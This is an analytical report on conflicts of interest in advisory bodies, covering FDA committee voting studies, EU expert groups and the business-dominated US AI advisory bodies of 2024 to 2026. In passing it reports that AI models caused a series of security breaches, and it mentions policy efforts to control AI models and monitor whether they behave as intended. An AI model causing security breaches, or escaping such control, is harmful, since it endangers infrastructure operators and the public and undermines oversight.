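| Criticism of a company or the industry | Willingness to give unwelcome advice | Criticism made in private, or criticism that helps the critic's own firm |

The best evidence comes from committees of outside experts that advise the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on particular products. Members usually vote in open meetings on a drug from a known company, called the sponsor. They must declare any financial ties, most often consulting fees or shares. Most members are doctors and researchers, not heads of drug companies, so the findings apply only loosely to boards of executives.

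### How drug advisers with financial ties vote

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the records of all 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. Recusals occurred in about 1% of members' appearances.

To see whether the conflicts mattered, the researchers took 76 meetings with a clear yes-or-no vote on a product and recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts. In the 43 meetings where this changed who voted, the margin became less favourable to the drug in 31 and more favourable in eight, but the recount did not reverse any result.

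The figure of 31 exaggerates the bias, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour of the drug. Excluding three members with conflicts from a 10–0 vote shrinks the margin to 7–0, although everyone agreed. The finding that no result changed covers only a minority of the 221 meetings, because most had no vote that the researchers could test. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* applied it to all 221, and supporters of the agency took it as proof that the conflict rules were working.

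A better comparison is between members who heard the same evidence and disagreed. In divided meetings, members with any conflict of interest were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. Lurie and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 10% greater likelihood, for each person with a conflict, that the meeting would favour the drug. The calculation compares individual votes, not meeting outcomes. RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff, repeated the mistake.

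The effect came from members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor, who were unexpectedly about 20% more likely to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the sponsor itself showed no clear difference, but only eleven meetings were usable for that test. The researchers suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally friendly attitude to the industry. The FDA may also have screened out the worst conflicts of interest involving sponsors before the meetings.

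Lurie's team worked for Public Citizen, the consumer group in the 1989 balance case, which had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The team had a motive to find bias but reported a weak effect. It also gave its data to ERG, a firm the FDA hired to study the same question.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors, and compared both groups with members who had no ties. Her results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

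| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | If members without ties had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The last column converts the odds ratios into probabilities for an imaginary drug on which the other members split evenly. Most members who had advised only the drug's sponsor would probably vote for it. A member paid by several companies has less reason to please any one of them.

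These figures do not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted for the drug without being paid. The distinction may not matter much to a minister choosing members, because the tie predicts the vote either way. It matters more if she hopes to solve the problem by making members give up their fees, since that might not change the votes of members who already favoured the company.

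Pham-Kanter's results are stronger evidence about sponsor ties than the eleven meetings in the earlier study. A few biased votes would not change the result when a committee votes 12–2, so both studies are compatible with the view, in a later paper that RAPS describes, that conflicts of interest have little effect on outcomes.

Members with financial conflicts can change the outcome of a close vote. Lurie and colleagues cite a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, held outside their study period. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

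### What disclosure and exclusion achieve

In January 2002 the FDA began to require more detailed disclosure at meetings about specific products. Members then almost always stated the type and value of a conflict, and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. But the new rules did not require them to name the competitor, and the share who did so fell from 54% to 1%. Although the public learned more about the conflicts, the levels of conflicts and recusals stayed about the same.

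Excluding everyone with a tie can also leave a committee without expertise it needs. One committee discussed the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that relying on a simple tally would exclude some good advisers along with the bad. Her results suggest that exclusions should start with people who work only for the sponsor.

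Still, agencies may be too quick to say that they cannot find experts without conflicts. Seven of the sixteen committees in the 2006 study had conflicts in at most 20% of appearances, compared with 51% for the anaesthetics committee. Some fields may have fewer independent experts, but the gap suggests that agencies' efforts to find them also matter.

### What a job title can hide

Judge Edwards wanted courts to infer members' points of view from their jobs and backgrounds. That works less well when a job title doesn't show who funds the member's organisation. FDA committees normally include a consumer representative and a patient representative, whose titles suggest they are independent of drug companies.

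Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked for drug-industry ties among the representatives at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. They searched online for advocacy groups in which each one was active, then checked whether drug companies had donated to those groups in the year of the meeting. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, at least one was active in a group funded by the sponsor of the drug under review.

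The most striking case was the nervous system drugs committee, where, at 89% of meetings, the consumer representative had ties to a group that drug companies helped to fund.

The true figures could be higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as having no drug-company donors when they could not find its donor list. The study does not show that these representatives voted differently, and a patient group can take a company's donation and still criticise its drug. But counting one consumer and one patient as two checks on the industry would often have overstated the number of checks.

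The FDA may know about some of these ties. It can issue a waiver when an outside relationship doesn't break the conflict-of-interest law but might make a member look partial. It issues these waivers at 27% of meetings but has never published them. The disclosure form covers these relationships in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form, so some members may have overlooked it.

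### Who gets seats on European expert groups

The European Commission, which drafts European Union laws, takes advice from more than 800 expert groups. Researchers have used the groups' membership lists to test whether the Commission favours business, and their findings depend on what they compare the lists with.

If companies and trade associations hold 70% of the seats on an advisory body, a campaigner who thinks business should have half will call it biased. But if business groups also make up 70% of the organisations that lobby the European Union, the officials who chose the members have not favoured business over the other groups available.

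*Biased Access*, by Rasmussen and Gross, compared the committees' members with a list of registered interest groups. Business dominated the committees but was not generally favoured in selection. This is good evidence that officials do not simply prefer companies. It is weaker evidence that the advice is balanced, because companies can afford to register and lobby in greater numbers, and the comparison does not correct for that advantage.

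An average across the whole system can also mislead. Vikberg (2020), in *Interest group access to Commission expert groups varies substantially across policy areas*, found that business had a much greater advantage in some fields than in others, so someone worried about banking or chemicals needs the figures for that field.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about European Union institutions, began an inquiry into the rules behind these appointments in May 2014, after an earlier complaint by the campaign coalition Alter-EU. She asked the European Commission for public calls for members, better conflict-of-interest rules and detailed minutes. She considered a group balanced if it had the different kinds of expertise its task required, and did not ask for equal numbers of members from different interests.

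The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016) normally requires officials to advertise for members and wait at least four weeks for applications. Companies, unions and campaign groups must join the public register of lobbyists before they can become members. Individuals who serve in a personal capacity must declare their interests.

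If officials find a conflict of interest, they can reject the applicant or keep him out of certain discussions and votes. They can also appoint him to represent an interest that several organisations share. That makes the interest visible, much as an American agency can by calling Hale a representative, but it may not change who is appointed.

The rules also entitle members who lose a vote to attach their reasons to the report. Minutes must be "meaningful and complete", but groups meet in private unless a majority of members and the responsible officials agree otherwise. The duty to seek balance applies only "as far as possible".

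The Ombudsman closed her inquiry in November 2017, largely satisfied. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had already complained in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that the reforms left big business unchallenged. The Ombudsman was assessing whether the procedures had improved, and they had. Better procedures might not change who held the seats, which was the campaigners' concern. She also judged the new minutes partly from best-practice examples that the European Commission chose to send her, so typical minutes may have been worse.

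### When the government follows the advice

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared the FDA's actions with its drug committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the agency had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. A high rate of agreement could mean that a committee is influential, or that its members say what officials want to hear.

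For new drugs, the comparison included 147 votes in favour of approval and 60 against, so an agency that ignored its committees and approved everything would have agreed with 71% of the votes. The real agency agreed with 88%, which is better, but less impressive than it seems without that baseline.

The FDA approved 97% of the drugs that won a favourable committee vote but, more revealingly, it also approved a third of those that lost. Many of these approvals came years later, when new trial results may have justified them. One year after the vote, the agency had followed 85% of the favourable votes and 88% of the unfavourable ones. The FDA therefore appears to overrule unfavourable votes more often if later approvals are counted, so its critics and defenders can support opposing claims by choosing different dates.

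In most cases where the agency later approved a drug after a negative vote, it did not consult the committee again. It also convened its committees less often, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An official who expects unwelcome advice can choose not to convene a committee, and a study of votes would not capture that decision.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement. The committees may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, argues that the FDA uses committees for public legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals. That is plausible, but the FDA may also avoid meetings because they take time and money, and the data are not enough to distinguish between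 these explanations.

Political scientists disagree about why agencies create committees. Doherty (2013) argues that agency heads in technical fields use them as a cheap source of expertise. She used records of committees that agencies created or renewed between 2001 and 2011 to test this against the possibility that agency heads want to control civil servants whose politics differ from their own. Parker and Parker, in *Contractual Politics and the Institutionalization of Bureaucratic Influence*, instead see the committees as part of unwritten bargains between interest groups and political parties.

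Another theory holds that Congress cannot watch every agency, so it gives interest groups a place in agency decisions and relies on them to complain when an agency strays. On this view, a member who speaks for an industry may make the committee more independent of the executive. But the industry will take its preferences to Congress along with its complaints, and groups without a seat are less likely to hear of a problem in time.

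### What access is worth to a company

Any private benefits from advisory seats might show up in share prices, government contracts or gentler regulation, but direct evidence is scarce. Andrews and Fahey (2025) study executives on the boards of British government departments, and note that earlier research had not examined people who hold such posts while still working in business. These boards closely resemble advisory committees, except that they help to run a department.

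The most useful American evidence comes from two finance professors, Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang, who examined 2,286 visits to the White House by senior executives between 2009 and 2015. Chief Executive's *CEOs Who Visit the White House Enjoy a Sizable Share-Price Bump* reports that meetings with the president came with an average abnormal return of about 0.9%, or $90 million for a company worth $10 billion. An abnormal return is a rise in the share price beyond what would be expected from the wider market's movements.

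Brown and Huang also found that companies received more government contracts after meeting federal officials and were more likely to get relief from regulation, according to Reason's *Access to Obama White House Brought Companies Better Stock Performance, Study Shows*.

CFO reports that the companies whose executives got meetings were larger, gave more to Obama's campaigns, spent more on lobbying and already had more government contracts than other companies. They might have won their next contracts without a meeting. An executive may also visit because a deal is nearly done, in which case investors are reacting to the deal rather than to the visit.

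The election of November 2016 provided a partial test, because it ended the value of knowing Obama's officials. Companies with access to his administration then had significantly lower returns than others, which makes it more likely that the access itself was valuable. But these companies may also have been the ones his policies helped, and their shares could have fallen because investors expected those policies to change.

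*Executives in Politics* found abnormal returns of 1.4%, or about $200 million in market value, within three days of a company's executive winning federal office. An elected politician has real power, so an advisory seat is probably worth less to a company. *Market reactions to non‐market strategy (2019)* suggests that companies may also gain when their people testify to Congress, even though witnesses have no power. An advisory seat might therefore be worth something too, but these studies don't measure its value.

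### The selection problem

Agencies do not choose companies or individual advisers at random. Suppose an agency appoints Hale, an executive at a chemical company, and her company wins a large contract the next year. The agency may have chosen her because her company was the best in the industry, which would also explain the contract. Comparing her company with the average chemical company would then count differences that existed before she joined as effects of the seat.

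A researcher could follow the same company before and after its executive's appointment, or compare it with one whose executive narrowly missed a seat. A researcher could also study sudden dismissals, such as Huffman's removal of every adviser at the Department of Homeland Security in January 2025. Because he removed them all, the dismissals did not depend on changes in any one company's fortunes. But he did so on inauguration day, when much other news could have moved share prices.

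Selection by the government is harder to detect. Suppose a minister has already decided on inspections every three years and appoints five retired engineers who have argued for that interval throughout their careers. None owns shares in a chemical company, all five sincerely vote for three years, and she adopts their advice. A study of financial ties would find no conflicts, and a study of adoption would find perfect agreement. Neither would show that she had chosen advisers whose advice she could predict.

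The drug studies avoid part of this problem by comparing members at the same meeting, who saw the same evidence about the same drug. But the studies cannot show how a different set of members would have voted. A researcher investigating that would need the names of people the agency considered and rejected, and preferably what they had already said about the subject.

### Whether members criticise the industry

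A committee is hard to trust if it never votes against what a company wants. The FDA's drug committees do fairly well by this standard. Daval and colleagues counted 219 meetings on new drugs, and the committees voted against approval at 66 of them (30%). However, the FDA chooses which drugs to send to the committees, and if it sends mostly doubtful ones, as it may, a 30% rejection rate could be lenient.

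The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft more harshly, but some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors. The finding that drug advisers with ties to a competitor tended to favour the sponsor's product suggests that rivals are not always hostile. They may share an outlook with the company under review, or expect to face the same kind of committee themselves. The board's criticism may therefore deserve a little more credit than its members' ties to competitors would suggest, although evidence about doctors who receive consulting fees is a poor guide to how technology executives behave.

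The strongest sign of independence from industry would be advice that costs a member's own company money. Votes on a single product rarely test this, because the sponsor's executives are not on the committee. Published dissents could help, since they show which member held which position. By 2017, members of a few European expert groups had used their new right to publish a dissent. Counting dissents would still miss members who gave way in discussion.

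### Eight questions to ask about any board

No single measure is reliable enough to use alone, and few boards publish enough data for a statistical study. A reader can still learn a good deal by using a board's charter, membership list and minutes to answer these questions.

1. Who appoints the members? Look for a public call for candidates and for groups, such as unions, that can name their own representative. If one official chose everybody, find out what the members had said about the subject before their appointment.

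2. Who can dismiss them, and for what reasons? Members with fixed terms can disagree more safely than members whom a minister can remove at will. The threat may work even if she never uses it.

3. What share of the members has a stake in the advice? Count shares, fees, employers and the donors behind advocacy groups. Record ties to one company separately from ties to several.

4. Do any members have opposed interests on the question at hand? The answer can change from one meeting to the next, even on a board with a union leader.

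5. Which conflict-of-interest rules did the government actually apply? A strict rule means little if every member has a waiver or falls outside it. Ask for the number of recusals as well as the text of the rule.

6. Does the board have its own staff and access to evidence? Members who depend on the ministry or the companies for every figure cannot easily check what they hear.

7. What does the board publish, and when? The most useful documents are the full report, any dissents, and minutes that record who argued for what. They are worth much more before the decision than after it.

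8. Does the government have a duty to respond? A good rule names the official who must answer, sets a deadline and requires reasons for rejecting the advice. Check whether past answers arrived on time and dealt with the main recommendations.

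## Executives on United States AI advisory bodies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, company heads have filled most of the seats on two federal bodies that advise on AI. The first, a Department of Homeland Security board, lasted less than a year. The second is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which was asked in October 2026 to report on the risks of AI. Neither body has had a veto, and there was no trade unionist on the 2024 board or among the council members named in March 2026.

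### The Homeland Security board

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the AI Safety and Security Board in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The board was to advise the homeland security secretary, and the companies and public bodies that run critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports, on the use of AI. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chaired the board and announced 22 members in April 2024. The board could not make rules or inspect AI models.

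| Interest | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software, chip and cloud companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Chuck Robbins (Cisco) |
| Other companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
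| Civil rights and public-interest groups | 4 | Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) |
| Universities and think tanks | 2 | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |
| Government | 3 | Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Arati Prabhakar (White House science adviser) |
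| Trade unions | 0 | |

Critics objected that the companies selling AI had too much say on a board about its safety. Mayorkas defended the choice, saying he wanted members who could put the advice into effect. He also said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which is why Meta and Elon Musk's X had no seat.

The mix of companies suited one part of the board's work, which was dividing responsibility between AI developers and the companies that use their systems. An airline that buys an AI system would like the developer to answer for its faults, while the developer would like the airline to answer for how it used the system. Both kinds of company sat on the board and knew something about the technology, so each could correct the other. Nobody on the board represented the workers who run power stations or maintain aircraft, and a union of such workers could have explained what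 happens when staff have to overrule the software.

The board's main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published in November 2024. It divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, developers should design their models to be secure from the start, evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, test them for bias and other failures, and make sure they are aligned with human values. It also encourages developers to protect privacy and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure.

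That advice placed very little burden on the AI companies on the board. Several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had already promised the Biden White House in July 2023 to test their models before release and to involve outside experts. A recommendation that developers pay for the damage when a model fails, for example, would have been better evidence of the board's independence from industry.

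The framework also came out nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. On 20 January 2025 he revoked the order that had called for the board, and his acting homeland security secretary dismissed its members and the department's other advisers. The department said in March that it would close the board.

### The terms of Executive Order 14177

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology three days after he took office. His executive order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), allows up to 24 members. The president's assistant for science and technology and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency co-chair the council and hold their seats through their government jobs. The president appoints the outside members, who should bring "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology,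 education, and innovation".

The council can only advise. It answers requests from the President or the co-chairs, and it must gather ideas from a long list of groups, including companies, universities, state governments and nonprofit organisations. Trade unions are not on that list, although the council's duties include informing policy on "the American worker". Members are unpaid, and the Department of Energy funds and staffs the council.

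The co-chairs have the most useful powers. Government agencies must give them scientific and technical information on request, but have no similar duty to ordinary members. The co-chairs also decide whether to request security clearances for members who lack them. An outside member who suspects that a government test has gone badly would therefore need a co-chair's help to see the results.

Trump delegated most of his duties under FACA to the energy secretary but kept the duty to report to Congress. The Act gives him a year to do so, so even a prompt advisory report on AI risk could go without a formal answer until late 2027.

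Under the order, the council ends on 23 January 2027 unless the President extends it. This deadline is probably not firm, because presidents routinely renew such bodies, sometimes many in a single order. But Trump appointed the first outside members in March 2026, which left them only ten months of the original term. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that the members' first recommendations were due within 90 days, but the executive order contains no such deadline.

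### The thirteen members named in March 2026

On 25 March 2026 Trump named 13 outside members. Twelve were current or former company leaders or investors. The thirteenth was John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics and also has a quantum computing start-up, Qolab. Most of the details below about members' business interests come from R&D World (2026).

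| Member | Main business post | Stake in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Alphabet | Returned in 2023 to lead Google's response on AI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Develops AI and uses it to place advertisements |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman and technology chief, Oracle | Partnership with OpenAI worth over $300 billion in five years |
| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair, Oracle | The same partnership |
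| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Nearly 90% of revenue from data centres and AI |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Sells AI chips in competition with Nvidia |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell Technologies | More than $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers |
| Marc Andreessen | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase and Paradigm | Paradigm invests in cryptocurrency and AI |
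| David Friedberg | Chief executive, The Production Board | Invests in farming and biotechnology |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Nuclear power deal with Meta for data centres |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Could sell power to data centres |
| John Martinis | Technology chief, Qolab | Quantum computing, another government priority |

Nine of the thirteen were together worth about $883 billion at the end of March, by R&D World's figures. The assets they hold matter more for their advice than how rich they are. Huang's estimated $137 billion depends heavily on Nvidia's share price, so a rule that cut demand for AI chips would cost him far more than any director's salary.

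The members also do business with one another. DeWitte wants to sell electricity to Zuckerberg's data centres, and Ellison needs chips for the computing capacity he has promised OpenAI, in which Andreessen's firm has invested. Their interests conflict on the price of chips or power, so one might correct another's claims. But nearly all of them stand to lose money if the country slows the building of data centres. If the government asks them whether to do so, the theory of cheap talk gives little reason to expect that twelve such advisers would reveal much more than one.

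The council had no labour representative, although its co-chair, Michael Kratsios, promised that it would focus on what new technologies would mean for American workers. Samuel Gompers in the First World War and Sidney Hillman in the Second had represented labour alongside industrialists. The council's members can tell the President a lot about which jobs they expect AI to change, and several of them sell the products that would change those jobs. They have less direct knowledge of how the affected workers would cope.

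### What changed from earlier councils

Presidents have long appointed people from industry to the science council, but they used to favor heads of research or technology over chief executives. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted eight university scientists among the 15 people who served in Trump's first term. Of the seven from industry, two were chief executives and five ran research or technology departments. Taylor found similar choices under presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden.

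By choosing chief executives, who can promise that their companies will act on a problem, Trump probably improved his chances of cooperation but somewhat weakened the technical advice. A head of research is more likely to know why an experiment failed, and can usually say so without worrying about the share price.

Biden's council had 28 members besides its chairs, 19 of them academic researchers, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. A council with that many professors has a bias too, since universities depend on federal research money. In its last months, Biden's council discussed a letter to him on the value of federal research and development.

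Trump can still widen the membership. Kenny Evans, who studies science policy at Rice University, told Scientific American that there was room for 11 more members. The number is probably nine, because the two co-chairs count towards the limit of 24. The White House said at the time of the first appointments that more would follow soon.

### Arguments over the roster

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized the council's members in a statement that Rock-Torcivia quotes: "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." She argued that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in policies the council was supposed to advise on. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

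She is right about the financial stakes, but her remark about credentials is too sweeping. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in subjects close to their companies' work. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, praised Su and Martinis as outstanding in science and technology.

Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the council had no biologist, which he thought left the country unprepared for competition in biotechnology. His complaint seemed stronger seven months later, when the task force asked the council to report on biosecurity. However, Friedberg invests in biotechnology, and the council can set up technical groups to bring in outside scientists, so the report could still draw on expertise in biology.

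Evans mildly defended the council's membership, saying that it normally reflects the president's priorities and that these members were about what one would expect from an administration interested in AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. That is a fair description, but it justifies the appointments only if the council's job is to help the President pursue goals he has already chosen. Someone who shares his enthusiasm for AI may give good advice on how to build it faster but poor advice on whether to do so.

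The executive order gives some support to Evans's reading. Its stated aim is to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which makes rapid development the starting point for the council's work. When David Sacks, the other co-chair, announced the members, he said they would make recommendations so that America "leads—and wins" in AI.

A lawsuit over the council's balance would face the same uncertainty as the cases about trade and food safety committees, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce its promise of diverse perspectives. The council's broad job would help a challenger, though, because it includes education and the American worker, subjects that many people besides executives know about and have a stake in.

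### Ethics rules and the case of Nvidia

The executive order does not make clear which ethics rules apply to the 13 members. It calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives" from outside government, which could mean either special government employees or representative members. Presidents have appointed members of earlier councils as special government employees. The order does not require the government to publish members' financial disclosures or waivers, and no waivers for these members seem to be public.

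Huang's position illustrates what the classification would change. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models, and he has lobbied the US government hard to let Nvidia sell them to China. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits his lobbying with helping to reverse a ban on such sales in 2025. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026.

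If the council advised on those exports, Huang would normally need a waiver to take part as a special government employee, but as a representative he could openly argue for them. Su, whose company sells competing chips, would also benefit from exports, so even if the two rivals agreed, the council might not learn whether the sales were safe.

The China decision also shows that a council seat may add little to the influence of an executive like Huang. He had helped win that decision by December 2025, three months before his appointment.

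NVIDIA announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as chief executive, and some reports from that week still say he has left. The company's board reinstated him on 23 November, and NVIDIA confirmed this the same day. His resignation would not by itself have ended his membership of the council, because the order does not make outside members' seats depend on their jobs.

The way Huang returned as CEO is more relevant to his independence. Nvidia's directors took input from senior government officials before they voted, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, and Trump publicly called the decision correct. Nvidia also needs export permission from this administration, though Huang may still tell the President things he does not want to hear.

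Sacks's status has also become less clear. At the end of September, Agence France-Presse, in The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), called him Trump's "former AI czar". The January 2025 order gives a co-chair's seat to whoever holds that post, but Trump can amend his own order or keep whom he likes, and Sacks was still co-chair in November. If he has left government, a venture capitalist from outside government now shares control of the council's agenda, whereas the original order provided for two officials.

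### A committee with a union member

The National AI Advisory Committee had a broader membership, which Congress partly determined. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires the commerce secretary to appoint members from universities, companies in different sectors, nonprofit and civil society groups, and federal laboratories. The civil society groups must include civil rights and disability rights organisations. The committee advises the President and the White House office that coordinates AI research, and also sends its reports to Congress.

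The statute makes the effect of AI on the workforce one of the committee's subjects but does not reserve a seat for a trade union. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed the first 27 members in 2022, she included Amanda Ballantyne, director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Most of the company members held posts below chief executive. For instance, James Manyika was a senior vice president at Google, and Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic.

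The one union member among 27 could not decide anything, but she could contradict a company's account of how AI was affecting its staff. The law did not require Raimondo to appoint her. A rule that names civil rights groups protects their place when the government changes, but labour has a place only if the secretary wants to hear from it. Mayorkas had civil rights leaders on his board without any such rule, but he appointed nobody from labour.

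The committee has less prestige than a president's council, so a chief executive may have little reason to attend. That is a disadvantage if the government mainly wants commitments from chief executives. But the committee has members who could recognise a bad answer to a question about jobs or discrimination.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up a separate AI task force at the end of September 2026, after AI models caused a series of security breaches. He calls it the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. Its members are cabinet officials, other Trump appointees and White House staff, so it is an internal government working group, not an advisory body of outsiders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is his deputy.

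The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI's rapid development. If the count runs from that meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the President's science council on AI risk in three areas:

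- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes
- control of AI models and accountability for them

These areas do not include the effect on workers, which Kratsios had called a focus of the council. The third area most directly affects the members' financial interests. A recommendation on who is accountable when a model causes harm could affect how much Google and Meta must spend on safeguards, and the value of Oracle's and Andreessen's investments if OpenAI has to pay for an accident.

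Kratsios is involved on both sides of the commission, since he co-chairs the council and attended the force's meeting on 12 November. He can tell the council what officials need, which should make the report more useful to them. He could just as easily discourage the members from making a recommendation that his colleagues would dislike.

Council members have traditionally worked through subcommittees, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, have prepared much of the text of the council's reports. If that continues with this report, the executives may shape the conclusions without writing the analysis. A reader would want to know which staff and outside experts took part before treating the report as the considered opinion of 13 people.

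### The meeting that moved

According to the announcement, the council would advise the new task force. It was due to meet on Friday 6 November, but the administration postponed the meeting that day. The Energy Department's website gave 13 November as the new date. CNA reported that technology shares had fallen sharply on Thursday, partly because investors expected a new Democratic Congress to slow AI development. The White House did not explain the postponement, so any link with the markets is a guess.

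No public account of a 13 November meeting, or of any report from it, seems to have appeared by early December. The council may have met without attracting attention, or officials may have moved the date again. The delay matters because, without an extension, the council's term would end about three weeks before the force's 120 days are up.

Biden's council had worked more openly. PCAST's *Public Agenda November 2024 Meeting* (2024) lists the letter on federal research, and a report on government computing research, for discussion and approval in a livestreamed session that people could also register to attend in person. The thirty minutes set aside for the letter were probably too short for a serious rewrite, and members would have settled most disagreements beforehand. But anyone could see which documents the council was about to approve and watch the members discuss them.

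The task force has not waited for the council's advice. On 12 November it discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to disclose cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. According to Shorouk News' Arabic article *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Bloomberg reported that officials on the task force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones.

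Both accounts came from the administration, and Bloomberg's source was an official who declined to be named because the meeting was closed. The aim is the same in both, but they differ on whether infrastructure operators or AI developers would benefit. If developers get the protection, it would be a change from October, when the same force warned them to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

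One argument for the softer approach is that a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about a breach, and some AI companies had disclosed breaches weeks or months late. The approach also benefits the companies. Neither fact shows whether executives persuaded the force to change its approach, since the officials could have reached the same view by themselves. Andrew Ferguson, who sits on the force, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which had begun preparing for possible legal action against AI companies over product safety.

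### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company. The accord is a set of promises about the companies' own conduct. It is not an advisory body, and the science council did not produce it. It supports independent auditors and safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and against unintended behaviour by AI models. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

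Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement that CNA (2026) summarised, the companies agreed to these milestones:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor whether models behave as intended |
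| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the company's board meet to review compliance |

These dates let outsiders check, for example, whether a company has an external auditor at the end of December. It is harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, because the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, and the agreed dates do not specify what the auditor must publish. The last milestone is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to meet it.

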